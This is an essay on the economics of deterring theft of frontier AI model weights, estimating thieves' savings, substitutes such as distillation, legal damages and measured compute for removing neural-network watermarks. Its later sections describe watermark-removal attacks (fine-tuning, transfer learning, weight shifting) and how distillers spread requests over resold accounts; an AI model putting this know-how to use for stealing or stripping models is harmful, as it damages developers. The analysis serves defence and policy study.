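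Ordinary cybercriminals share their tools. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) reports that Russian hackers sold an attack on a Windows flaw to anyone who would pay $4,000. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, tested the idea on two million attack signatures recorded by the security firm Symantec. They found that mass attackers seldom build their own tools. Most take tools from a common pool and use them until they stop working, because developing a new one costs much more than maintaining an old one. By the same logic, a thief will first try the removal methods that already exist, so a new kind of mark that resists all of them offers some protection until somebody develops a method that works. A group capable of stealing weights from a leading laboratory may be less reluctant to develop its own, since Allodi and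 colleagues distinguish mass attackers from those who tailor their methods to one valuable target.

Development is also becoming cheaper. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models make attacks profitable that used to require too much human labour. In one test, they searched half a million Enron emails for passwords. A language model found more than 600, about twice as many as a conventional tool, but the search cost $60 to $100 instead of $1.50. The extra expense was worthwhile only if a password was worth more than about $0.40, and that threshold falls as models get cheaper. Adapting a removal method to a new mark is the kind of skilled work that AI can take over, so an R based on researchers' salaries may soon be out of date.

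### Objections to the model

Real thieves misjudge their costs. In Becker's theory, which doesn't require perfect knowledge, deterrence depends on what the thief believes. A thief who thinks removal costs 20 when it costs 90 will steal the model, harming the owner even though the theft loses money. The more potential thieves there are, the more likely it is that at least one badly underestimates the cost. An owner should therefore aim for an R well above break-even and publish credible evidence of it, because a thief who doesn't know about the mark can't take the cost of removing it into account.

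A harder problem is that nobody knows p₀, because owners hear only about the thefts they discover and so can't calculate what share of thieves they catch. They can instead calculate how high p₀ would have to be. In the first case it was 47.5%, and an owner may have a fair idea whether detection and punishment are anywhere near that likely. *The Iterated Weakest Link*, by Böhme and Moore, covers a related uncertainty, about which defences to choose, and raises the possibility that tolerating some successful attacks is more rational than over-investing. For a watermark, that could mean accepting a theft that brings the thief little and costs the owner less than a stronger mark would.

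Some attackers aren't motivated by money. Carlini and colleagues mention curiosity, ideology, sabotage and national security as other motives. The inequality barely applies to an intelligence service that no court can punish. Someone who steals weights to publish them anonymously has no reason to remove the mark, because it identifies the model's owner, not the thief.

Competitors fit the model better. As Schechter and Smith point out, they profit from the victim's losses as well as from what they take. The owner can add that profit to G, but the total may exceed the cost of retraining. If a rival in the first case gained an extra 20 from the damage to the owner's business, R would have to reach 101, so a mark that cost 100 to remove, the same as retraining the model, would not quite stop that rival.

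## How much does a thief save by taking frontier weights?

The saving depends on what the thief would have spent without the theft. A company that wants a model as good as the best ones, and has no cheaper substitute, has to train it. It pays for the final training run, the failed runs and experiments before it, data, human feedback and staff, and it has to wait for the work to finish. A thief who takes the weights avoids all of this, but still needs hardware to run the model and the knowledge to build the next one.

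### The final training run

The cost of a run follows from its size and from the speed and price of the chips:

cost = FLOP / (FLOP per second per chip × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second needs 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 7 × 10⁷ chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is near the top of the range for most of Anthropic's recent Claude models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026, with the article *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most Claude models released that year had taken less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports the same figure. The 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a program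 rewards good results, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The largest models may have needed more. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the post, guesses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0.

Another company might need more operations than Anthropic did to train an equally good model. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks the company trains more efficiently than its rivals. A thief's saving depends on the thief's own efficiency, so a saving of 3 × 10²⁶ operations could mean a very large model or a smaller one that a less skilled team would otherwise have to reproduce.

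The chip figures need updating too. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. They assume that the chip runs at 15 to 35% of that peak during the first and longest stage of training, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and that an hour of chip time costs $1.50 to $3.00. With these figures, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs between $120 million and $560 million. Values near the middle, 23% and $2.10, give about $260 million.

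Their chip is the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower memory and slower connections between chips. A developer with full-speed chips could well do better. The $140 million above corresponds to using about 40% of the peak. Arithmetic with fewer digits also lowers the cost. Denain and Wu put the chip's peak at 1.513 × 10¹⁵ in that mode, which would cut the $260 million by about a third if the chips stayed equally busy.

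Reinforcement learning raises the cost because the model spends much of this stage writing out attempts, which keeps the chips less busy. Denain and Wu assume the chips run at 5 to 20% of their peak speed. If half of the 10²⁶ operations went to reinforcement learning at 10%, the run would cost about $420 million. Anthropic hasn't published how much of the computation went to reinforcement learning, so $260 million seems a fair middle estimate, though it could be off by a factor of two in either direction.

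### Failed runs and experiments

Developers test ideas on smaller models, in what Epoch AI calls "derisking runs", before committing to a large run. Some large runs also fail or produce models that developers never release.

Denain and Wu compared what OpenAI and two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, spent on R&D computing with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. Final runs made up 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. For every dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI spent $9.40 on other R&D computing, Z.ai $7.10 and MiniMax $3.40.

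The OpenAI figures are for 2024, when the company spent about $5 billion on research computing, including about $500 million on final runs. Those amounts are out of date, since Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitments for all computing in 2026 at about $50 billion. The proportions may have changed less, but they are also uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about its video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2%, close to Z.ai's.

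A thief who had built a model instead would not have had to repeat all of this work. Part of a research budget goes to later models, and a company behind the frontier can learn from publications and rumours which ideas are worth trying. For that reason, Denain and Wu expected such companies to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits the prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to test it well. For a well-informed team that already has a working method, experiments might add only 50 cents to each dollar spent on the final run, compared with perhaps the $9.40 that OpenAI spent for a team that had to find out everything for itself.

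### Data, human feedback and staff

The cost of training data varies widely with how a developer gets it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had earlier ruled that buying printed books, scanning them and training on them was lawful. At $20 a copy, the same number of books would cost $10 million, plus the cost of scanning. A company that retrains the model can buy and scan books, so the settlement is a poor guide to what a thief saves.

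Human feedback consists of answers and grades that people write to show a model what good work looks like. It is expensive when those people are doctors, lawyers or programmers. A million tasks at $100 each would cost $100 million.

Developers rarely publish what they spend on either item, and Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other spending, but company totals give a rough limit. According to Epoch AI figures reproduced by the blog Awesome Capital (2026), computing made up 57 to 70% of all spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. Everything else, including salaries, data, offices and advertising, came to 43 to 75 cents per dollar of computing. Someone who only wants to build a model needs no advertising, so an allowance of 30 cents per dollar of computing for staff, data and feedback seems reasonable. This allowance is rough because the computing total in those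 accounts also includes the cost of serving customers.

### What is a head start worth?

Training a model instead of stealing one would also take the thief longer. At the middle estimate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 1.2 × 10⁸ chip-hours. Fifty thousand chips would finish it in a little over three months, but ten thousand would need more than sixteen months. Experiments add to the delay, and extra chips shorten them less than they shorten the training run, because a team often needs one result before it can plan the next test.

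To price the delay, suppose that a model is worth $2,000 million to a thief today, but only $1,870 million in six months, because the thief would miss half a year of profits. Building one costs $920 million. The thief could build it and end up with 1,870 − 920 = $950 million, or steal it and have $2,000 million. Stealing is better by $1,050 million, which is the building cost plus the $130 million that the delay would have cost. If D is the cost of delay, the thief's gain from the earlier deterrence model becomes

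G = min(A + D, V),

where A is the replacement cost in money alone and V is the value of having the model now.

Anthropic's accounts give an idea of how large D could be. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter of 2026. That margin is too low for a thief, because it deducts Anthropic's research spending, which a thief avoids. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure that quarter at nearly $10 billion, which leaves about 40% of revenue. A thief with sales equal to 1% of Anthropic's would take in $56 million a month and keep about $22 million before paying staff. Over six months that would be about $130 million, or about $1.3 billion if the thief's sales equaled 10% of Anthropic's.

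Few thieves could sell that much without attracting attention. D may be close to zero for a thief who uses the model only internally or has no urgent need for it.

### What theft does not supply

A thief who takes frontier weights doesn't save the cost of the hardware for serving the model to customers, because a company that has just trained its own model still has to get that hardware too. Renting 10,000 chips at $2.10 an hour each costs either of them $184 million a year, and serving many customers takes a great deal of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and another $0.9 billion a year to operate, and that OpenAI's data centres hold the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. Any estimate of the saving that starts from a developer's total budget therefore has to subtract serving hardware. For example, EconoTimes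 reports in *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* that Anthropic spent that amount in the first half of 2026, but the sum covers answering customers' questions as well as research.

A thief with only a few hundred chips can't serve many people, so V, the model's value to that thief, is low. The gain is limited by V when V is smaller than A + D.

The cost of serving software reduces the thief's savings. Someone who trained the model would already have much of the code that describes how the weights fit together, splits a large model across many chips, and handles thousands of requests at once. A thief who took only the weights would have to write this code or adapt free software. A small team could probably do that in a few months for several million dollars, which is too little to affect the totals below.

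Missing know-how is a much larger deduction from the thief's savings. The experiments behind a finished model also teach the staff which methods work, and they use that knowledge to build the next one. A thief avoids paying for the experiments but doesn't learn what the staff learned from them. Developers guard this knowledge separately from their weights. When the evaluation organisation METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

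A stolen model also becomes outdated. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model, which the company plans to start training in January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At the middle price above, that final run alone would cost around $3.9 billion, and having the stolen weights would not reduce that cost. Testing new ideas also takes a lot of computing, which Epoch AI gives as one reason developers with the most chips keep an advantage. A thief can partly make up for this by using the stolen model for research. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work of improving training methods, so this part of the deduction may shrink.

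Nobody has measured how much of the spending on experiments buys lasting know-how. The estimate below assumes half of it does and counts only the other half as a saving.

### A low, middle and high estimate

In the low case, the thief already has a good training method, wants a model that takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and is in no hurry. In the middle case, the model takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the thief would have needed as many experiments per dollar of training as MiniMax, and a six-month head start brings in sales equal to 1% of Anthropic's over that period. In the high case, the model takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the thief would have needed OpenAI's ratio of experiments to training, and the head start brings in 10% of Anthropic's sales. All three cases assume that training costs $260 million per 10²⁶ FLOP.

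| Saving, in millions of dollars | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 130 | 260 | 780 |
| Failed runs and experiments, at half their cost | 30 | 450 | 3,700 |
| Staff, data and human feedback | 50 | 210 | 1,300 |
| Head start | 0 | 130 | 1,300 |
| Total | 210 | 1,050 | 7,080 |

The high total is about 34 times the low one, and experiments account for more than half of the difference. The size of the final run affects the total beyond its own row, because the amounts for experiments and staff grow with it. Different chip prices and speeds could halve or double the amount in every row except the last.

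The middle total also depends on the assumption about know-how. It would rise to about $1.6 billion if all the spending on experiments counted as a saving, and fall to about $470 million if none of it did.

The high case is probably too high for any model released so far. Before the deduction for know-how, it implies $8.1 billion of research computing for a single model, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its computing in the first half of 2026. A thief who would otherwise have trained a model like most of the 2026 Claude models seems more likely to save between a few hundred million and two billion dollars.

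To make stripping a mark unprofitable for the thief in the middle case, the owner has to compare the removal cost with the full cost of producing an equal model, including the experiments, the people and the delay. A comparison with the final run is enough only for a thief who already knows how to train the model. If stripping took as many operations as the final run, the thief in the middle case would pay $260 million to save $1,050 million, and would still be $790 million ahead. Yet the removal ratio, measured in compute, would be 1, and the mark would seem to meet the retraining standard. In practice the thief's advantage would be somewhat smaller, since a removal of that size takes months and uses up part of the head start.

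### How courts price the same saving

American courts make a similar calculation when they set damages for stolen trade secrets. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, an owner can recover its actual loss and the thief's unjust enrichment, as long as the two don't count the same money twice. One measure of unjust enrichment is "avoided development costs", meaning what the thief would have spent to develop the secret independently. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add as much as twice the damages.

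In *Syntel v. TriZetto*, a contractor, Syntel, had used TriZetto's secrets to compete for work on the software TriZetto makes for health insurers. In 2020 a New York jury awarded TriZetto about $285 million for the development costs Syntel had avoided, and the trial judge upheld the award. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit overturned it in 2023. TriZetto had lost only about $8.5 million in profits, its secrets had kept their value, and a court order already barred Syntel from using them again. In the court's view, TriZetto had suffered no further harm that an award of avoided costs could compensate.

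The appeals court did not rule out such awards where a theft damages the secret's value. Publishing stolen weights does that, though an anonymous leaker is unlikely to be able to pay. Other courts have been more generous. In *Epic Systems v. Tata*, the Seventh Circuit in 2020 upheld $140 million for avoided research costs, although Tata had not sold a product based on the stolen information, because the information could still have given Tata a head start.

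The difference is large enough to decide whether an intact mark deters the thief in the middle case. In that case, the thief avoids $920 million in development costs, not counting the head start. With the maximum addition, the thief could owe $2,760 million, and a 38% chance of having to pay it would cancel the gain of $1,050 million. If the court awarded only lost profits, and those were about $130 million, it could order at most $390 million with the same addition. The thief could then expect to come out ahead even if detection were certain, unless a court stopped the use of the model early or the thief also had to pay a criminal fine.

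## What would the thief use instead of stolen weights?

The thief in the middle case avoids spending $920 million on training an equal model. This saves money only if the thief would otherwise have trained one, because the replacement cost A is the price of the cheapest way to get equal capability.

The thief can download an open-weight model and train it further, or distil a closed model by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Either route may be cheaper than retraining. Companies use such shortcuts. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the start-up Cursor used Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, to help build its coding agent. Another developer, Thinking Machines, used Kimi to generate early training data for its own model.

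Yet many customers still pay more for the best closed models. According to Fortune, Anthropic's Claude Fable costs $50 per million output tokens, while Kimi K3 costs $15. Those customers evidently don't consider the open model an equal, so a fair comparison has to put a price on the difference in quality.

### Adapting an open-weight model

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Newer measurements of single skills show longer lags. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of findings, includes a September 2026 estimate of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and an October estimate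 of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber.

Estimates of the lag differ even for the same model. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, puts its V4 model three to six months behind the frontier, according to Lawfare. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, puts it about eight months behind. For Z.ai's GLM-5.2, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates a lag of 3.4 months, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was then about six months old.

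A model that is only a few months behind a closed model can also be far behind the best one. GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, when Claude Fable 5 already had 60. A month later, Kimi K3 came within three points of Fable 5 at about a third of the cost per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But Moonshot admitted that K3 had a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. A gap of a few index points may therefore understate the difference users notice.

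Artificial Analysis has since moved to a harder version of its index, on which Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scores only 32 points. Its comparison of open-weight models, *Vergleich von Modellen mit offenen Gewichten*, listed Kimi K3.1 Pro first in November 2026 with 46 points and the next model with 33. A thief who wants a good open substitute therefore depends heavily on one developer.

Downloading the weights costs almost nothing, and the price of adapting them follows from the formula for training compute. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token, so the smaller number goes into the formula. Fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens takes

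6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹ × 10¹¹ ≈ 6.2 × 10²² FLOP.

At $260 million per 10²⁶ FLOP, that costs about $160,000. A much larger project, with 5 trillion tokens, would cost about $8 million. It would take 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than half of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for the entire training of Kimi K2.5, an earlier model in the family.

People and experiments cost more than the training run. The middle case's allowances, $1.70 of experiments per dollar of training and another 30% for staff, data and feedback, raise the $8 million to about $30 million. The true figure could easily be twice that, because a model spread over hundreds of chips is awkward to train and the chips may spend more time waiting. Even $60 million would be a small fraction of $920 million.

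Further training can make an open model as good as a closed one at a particular job, such as answering an insurer's customers. It is much less likely to make the open model as good at everything. If $30 million were enough for that, the developers of open models would presumably have spent it already.

### Distilling a closed model

A closed model's answers are cheap to collect. Epoch AI estimates that someone can distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. At Fable's price of $50 per million tokens, 4 billion would cost $200,000 and 100 billion would cost $5 million.

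Most of the expense is in developing the model that learns from the answers. Epoch AI's evidence weakly suggests that distillation can bring a developer close to broad frontier capability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. If distillation cuts compute to a quarter and the other development costs shrink in proportion, the $920 million falls to $230 million, or $235 million including the answers. A thief could instead train an open-weight model on the answers for perhaps $35 million in all, but would probably get a narrower copy.

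Such copies of R1 lost more accuracy in science than in mathematics. A copy built on the open-weight model Qwen2.5, with 32 billion parameters, scored 94.3% on a mathematics benchmark, against 97.3% for R1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 62.1% against 71.5%. A copy with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% in mathematics but only 49.1% in science, so someone who tested only its mathematics would badly overrate it.

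American developers and officials think that Chinese companies have been distilling on a very large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three of them of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that spread the requests over many accounts and replaced any account that Anthropic closed. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

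The White House addressed the matter on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum to government departments, listed as NSTM-4 in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Michael Kratsios, the office's director, wrote of "industrial-scale" campaigns by foreign entities based mainly in China. But he also wrote that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted in Asia Times.

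On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that the agencies alleged the six had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies also disputed DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. At the prices above, that data need not have cost much to buy, and the years of someone else's research it replaced would have cost far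 more.

None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3. China's commerce ministry then denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The foreign ministry also rejected the September advisory and credited China's progress to self-reliance, as The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports.

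Even if the accusations are correct, a count of exchanges doesn't show how much a model improved. If MiniMax collected 100 billion tokens in 13 million exchanges, each exchange averaged about 7,700 tokens. At that rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have yielded a little over a billion tokens, less than a third of what Epoch AI thinks it takes to distil R1. DeepSeek may have collected much more from other American models, but the campaign that Anthropic found looks too small to explain a whole model.

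Epoch AI gives another reason for doubt. A model typically needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings, and a distiller still has to pay for that. Anthropic thinks distillation can do more, and argues that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic has the best access to data on the traffic, but it also campaigns for export controls on chips, which gives it an interest in the conclusion. The evidence is thin, but a several-fold saving seems a reasonable estimate.

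Distillation also carries some legal risk, which counts against it just as the risk of punishment counts against theft. The risk looks small now. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised extraction. The risk would rise if courts took a harder line, or if a watermark in the original model passed to the copy.

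Owners can make distillation more expensive by closing accounts faster. The three agencies also suggest that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. If that works, distillers will have to discard or check much of their data, though some honest customers will get worse answers without knowing it.

### Training from scratch, but later

Training an equal model from scratch still costs $920 million for a thief who wants it as soon as possible. A company that starts later can often train one for less. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released less than six months after GPT-5, took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth as much. The two models scored 148 and 150 on the Capabilities Index, a difference well within the margin of error.

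At the same price per operation, the final run would have cost about $15 million for Kimi K2.5 and $170 million for GPT-5. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of the difference came from distillation and how much from better methods. Either way, the original developer's spending is a poor guide to what a competent follower would have to spend.

### What the difference in quality is worth

A substitute that is slightly worse can still remove most of the reason to steal. Suppose the thief's possible substitutes are worth V₁, V₂ and so on to the thief, and cost C₁, C₂ and so on. The thief would choose the one with the largest surplus of value over cost, or go without if every surplus is negative. Stealing therefore gains only

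G = V − max(0, V₁ − C₁, V₂ − C₂, …),

where "max" means the largest amount in the brackets. If the only substitute is an equal model that costs A and arrives late, at a loss of D, its surplus is V − D − A, and the formula gives min(A + D, V) as before.

Suppose the thief for whom a frontier model is worth $2,000 million today and $1,870 million in six months is a large company that wants it for its own staff. Open-weight models will probably match today's frontier in about six months, so the company can wait, download one and spend $30 million adapting it. Suppose also that distillation takes six months and produces a copy worth 95% of the $1,870 million.

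| What the company does instead of stealing | Value, $ million | Cost, $ million | Surplus, $ million | Gain from stealing, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes without | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Trains an equal model | 1,870 | 920 | 950 | 1,050 |
| Distils a closed model | 1,780 | 235 | 1,545 | 455 |
| Waits for an equal open-weight model | 1,870 | 30 | 1,840 | 160 |

Waiting has the largest surplus, so the theft is worth $160 million, 85% less than the $1,050 million estimate based on retraining alone. The result isn't very sensitive to the lag. The theft would be worth about $117 million with a four-month lag and about $203 million with an eight-month lag.

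Even $160 million probably overstates what the theft is worth, because the company could use an open-weight model while it waited. If today's best one could already do 80% of the work, the delay would cost $26 million instead of $130 million, and the theft would be worth only $56 million. That is the value of the stolen model's advantage over the open one for a few months, plus the cost of adaptation.

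For a thief who sells access to the model, the calculation is different but the result is similar. An open-weight model is a poor substitute for this thief because every competitor can download it too. More than fifteen companies already offer Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis. But once an open-weight model matches the stolen one, customers have no reason to pay a premium for the stolen one. Most of the stolen model's value V therefore lies in its head start before that happens, which is worth about $130 million to $1,300 million for six months, depending on sales.

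For the company in the table, stripping the mark would be unprofitable at a removal cost of $160 million, only about a sixth of the cost of retraining. If the owner also closed the interface to distillers, that would affect a thief who couldn't wait, but not this company, for which waiting was already better than distilling.

### When there is no substitute

Retraining is still the right baseline when the thief can't get what they need from an open model or an interface. The clearest case is a model that its developer uses only internally. Outsiders cannot collect its answers, and open-weight models may take much longer to match it than the models on sale. Epoch AI expects that leading developers could keep their strongest models to themselves or to selected customers, partly for this reason. In the middle case, a thief who took such a model would again save about $1,050 million, or more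 if the model was further ahead.

Some buyers also need the best model available. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, argues that the best closed models keep opening up more valuable tasks, which leaves open models permanently catching up. A weaker model that fails completely at a task is worth nothing for that task, however well it scores elsewhere. An intelligence service that wants to find software flaws before its rivals do might need the best model, since a lag of six or seven months is long in that work. But whether a weaker model is good enough depends more on the task than on the field. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could turn published but not yet distributed Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

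Companies could also stop releasing open models. Epoch AI describes Meta moving away from open release and then promising open versions again, and sees signs that Alibaba is tending towards closed models. If Moonshot stopped publishing its weights, the lag could grow considerably, and the thief's saving would grow with it.

Someone who already has the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and strips a mark to hide a breach of the licence can't count that model as a free substitute. The best open alternative in November's comparison scored 13 points lower, so a licensee who needs the stronger performance would have to obey the licence, pay for a closed model or train a new one.

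## How much compute did removal take in tests on image classifiers?

The thief also needs to know the removal cost, R. Researchers can measure it directly on image classifiers, which are small enough to train, mark and attack many times. In those tests, attackers could usually remove a mark with less compute than training required, and some marks took almost no compute to remove.

### Eleven marks and a common set of attacks

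Developers of early watermarks tended to test them against a few attacks they chose themselves. Lukas and colleagues instead ran a common set of attacks against eleven published schemes, including Uchida's and Adi's. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images, and ImageNet, which has 1.28 million larger ones in a thousand classes. As before, an attack succeeded if the model failed the owner's test and lost at most five points of accuracy. The attacker knew which scheme the owner had chosen but not its settings.

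In these tests, an attack counted as fast if it took less than 25% of the time needed to train an unmarked ImageNet model, medium if it took 25 to 75%, and slow if it took longer. Distorting the images before they reach the model needs no training, but it seldom defeated a mark. Altering the stolen model, for instance by fine-tuning it briefly, was usually much quicker than copying it by training a new network on its answers. Training a copy from random weights took about as long as training the original. Transfer learning, which starts the copy from a public model built for another task, took about 40% of the training time on CIFAR-10 and 23% on ImageNet.

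Every scheme failed against at least one attack, but no single published attack worked against all of them. Transfer learning was the most effective, though two marks survived it on ImageNet. When Lukas and colleagues combined it with another standard training technique, the combination worked against all eleven marks on both data sets. The best attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they lowered it by at most two points for ten of the schemes and three for the other.

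Training the ImageNet model took about 100 hours on one rented processor at $0.43 an hour, or $43. Transfer learning took 23 hours and cost about $10. Lukas and colleagues conclude that computing costs this low probably don't deter anyone.

The resulting ratio of 0.23 leaves out the cost of the public model, which Google had already trained and released. It also reflects the cost of replacing the marked model more than the cost of removing the mark, since transfer learning needs only the marked model's outputs. For this classifier, a thief with suitable images would have saved only about $10 of computing by stealing the model file.

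Altering the stolen file took even less compute, and it defeated every mark on ImageNet except one. One such attack on marks in the weights shifts the weights slightly, then fine-tunes the model with five passes over a third of the training images. The transfer-learning attack took 23 hours to make five passes over all the images with a larger network, so the weight-shifting attack should have taken less than eight hours, or under 8% of the training time.

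The exception was a scheme by Jia and colleagues, which trains the network to handle the secret inputs with the same internal features as ordinary ones. None of the alterations removed this mark from the ImageNet model while keeping the model accurate enough. The attacker had to copy the model instead, which cost about $10 and lowered accuracy by three points. This was the best result for an owner on ImageNet, but it reached only about a quarter of the retraining standard.

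### How many images did the attacker need?

In the main tests, attackers who altered the model had a third of the training images, while those who copied it had all of them but no labels. Lukas and colleagues then measured how few images a copy needed. On CIFAR-10, a copy trained from random weights needed about 20,000 images, or 40% of the original number, while transfer learning from a public model needed only about 5,000. On ImageNet, both methods needed at least 500,000 images, or 39%, though transfer learning still took less time.

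The images also had to resemble the original ones. When the attackers used photographs from another collection to train a copy from random weights, almost all the marks survived on CIFAR-10, and the copy never became accurate on ImageNet. An attacker with $10 but no suitable photographs could not have carried out the ImageNet attack, though other attacks are designed for attackers with far less data.

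### Estimating the cost of fine-tuning

Many experiments don't report how long removal took. If the attacker fine-tunes the same network that the owner trained, we can still estimate the ratio of removal compute to training compute. For each, we multiply the number of images by the number of passes over them, then divide the removal figure by the training figure.

*Fine-tuning Is Not Enough* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that slightly distorts every incoming image and fine-tunes the model to handle the distortion. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* tests fine-tuning alone against five trigger-set schemes, on a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer type of image model.

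| Test on CIFAR images | Original training | Fine-tuning | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | about 60 passes over 50,000 images | 10 passes over 25,000 images | 0.08 |
| *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks*, convolutional network | 50 passes over 34,860 images | 50 passes over 14,940 images | 0.43 |
| *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks*, vision transformer | 100 passes over 34,860 images | 50 passes over 14,940 images | 0.21 |

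Attacks that used more compute were not more reliable. In the tests of fine-tuning alone, the damage to the mark varied with the scheme, the kind of secret image and the size of each adjustment to the weights. Larger adjustments take no extra compute, so a short attack with large adjustments may remove a mark that survives a long attack with small ones.

Guo and colleagues report very high success rates at a ratio of 0.08, but part of their attack is evasion. The thief has to distort the owner's secret images before the model receives them, so the attack may fail once the owner has the model file.

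### When copying cost more than training

Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, aimed to make attacking the mark cost a thief more than a licence would. Their scheme trains the mark into the model from the start, so that the model's ordinary accuracy depends on it. Fifty passes of fine-tuning did not affect the mark, and deleting units reduced the model's accuracy before it damaged the mark.

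In another test, the attacker copied a classifier that recognises German traffic signs. The attacker had 5,000 of the roughly 39,000 training images, generated many more to use as queries, and trained a new model on the classifier's answers. The copy was about 95% accurate, compared with 96.1% for the original. The attack took about 9.5 times as long as training from scratch on labelled images, and most of that time went into generating the queries.

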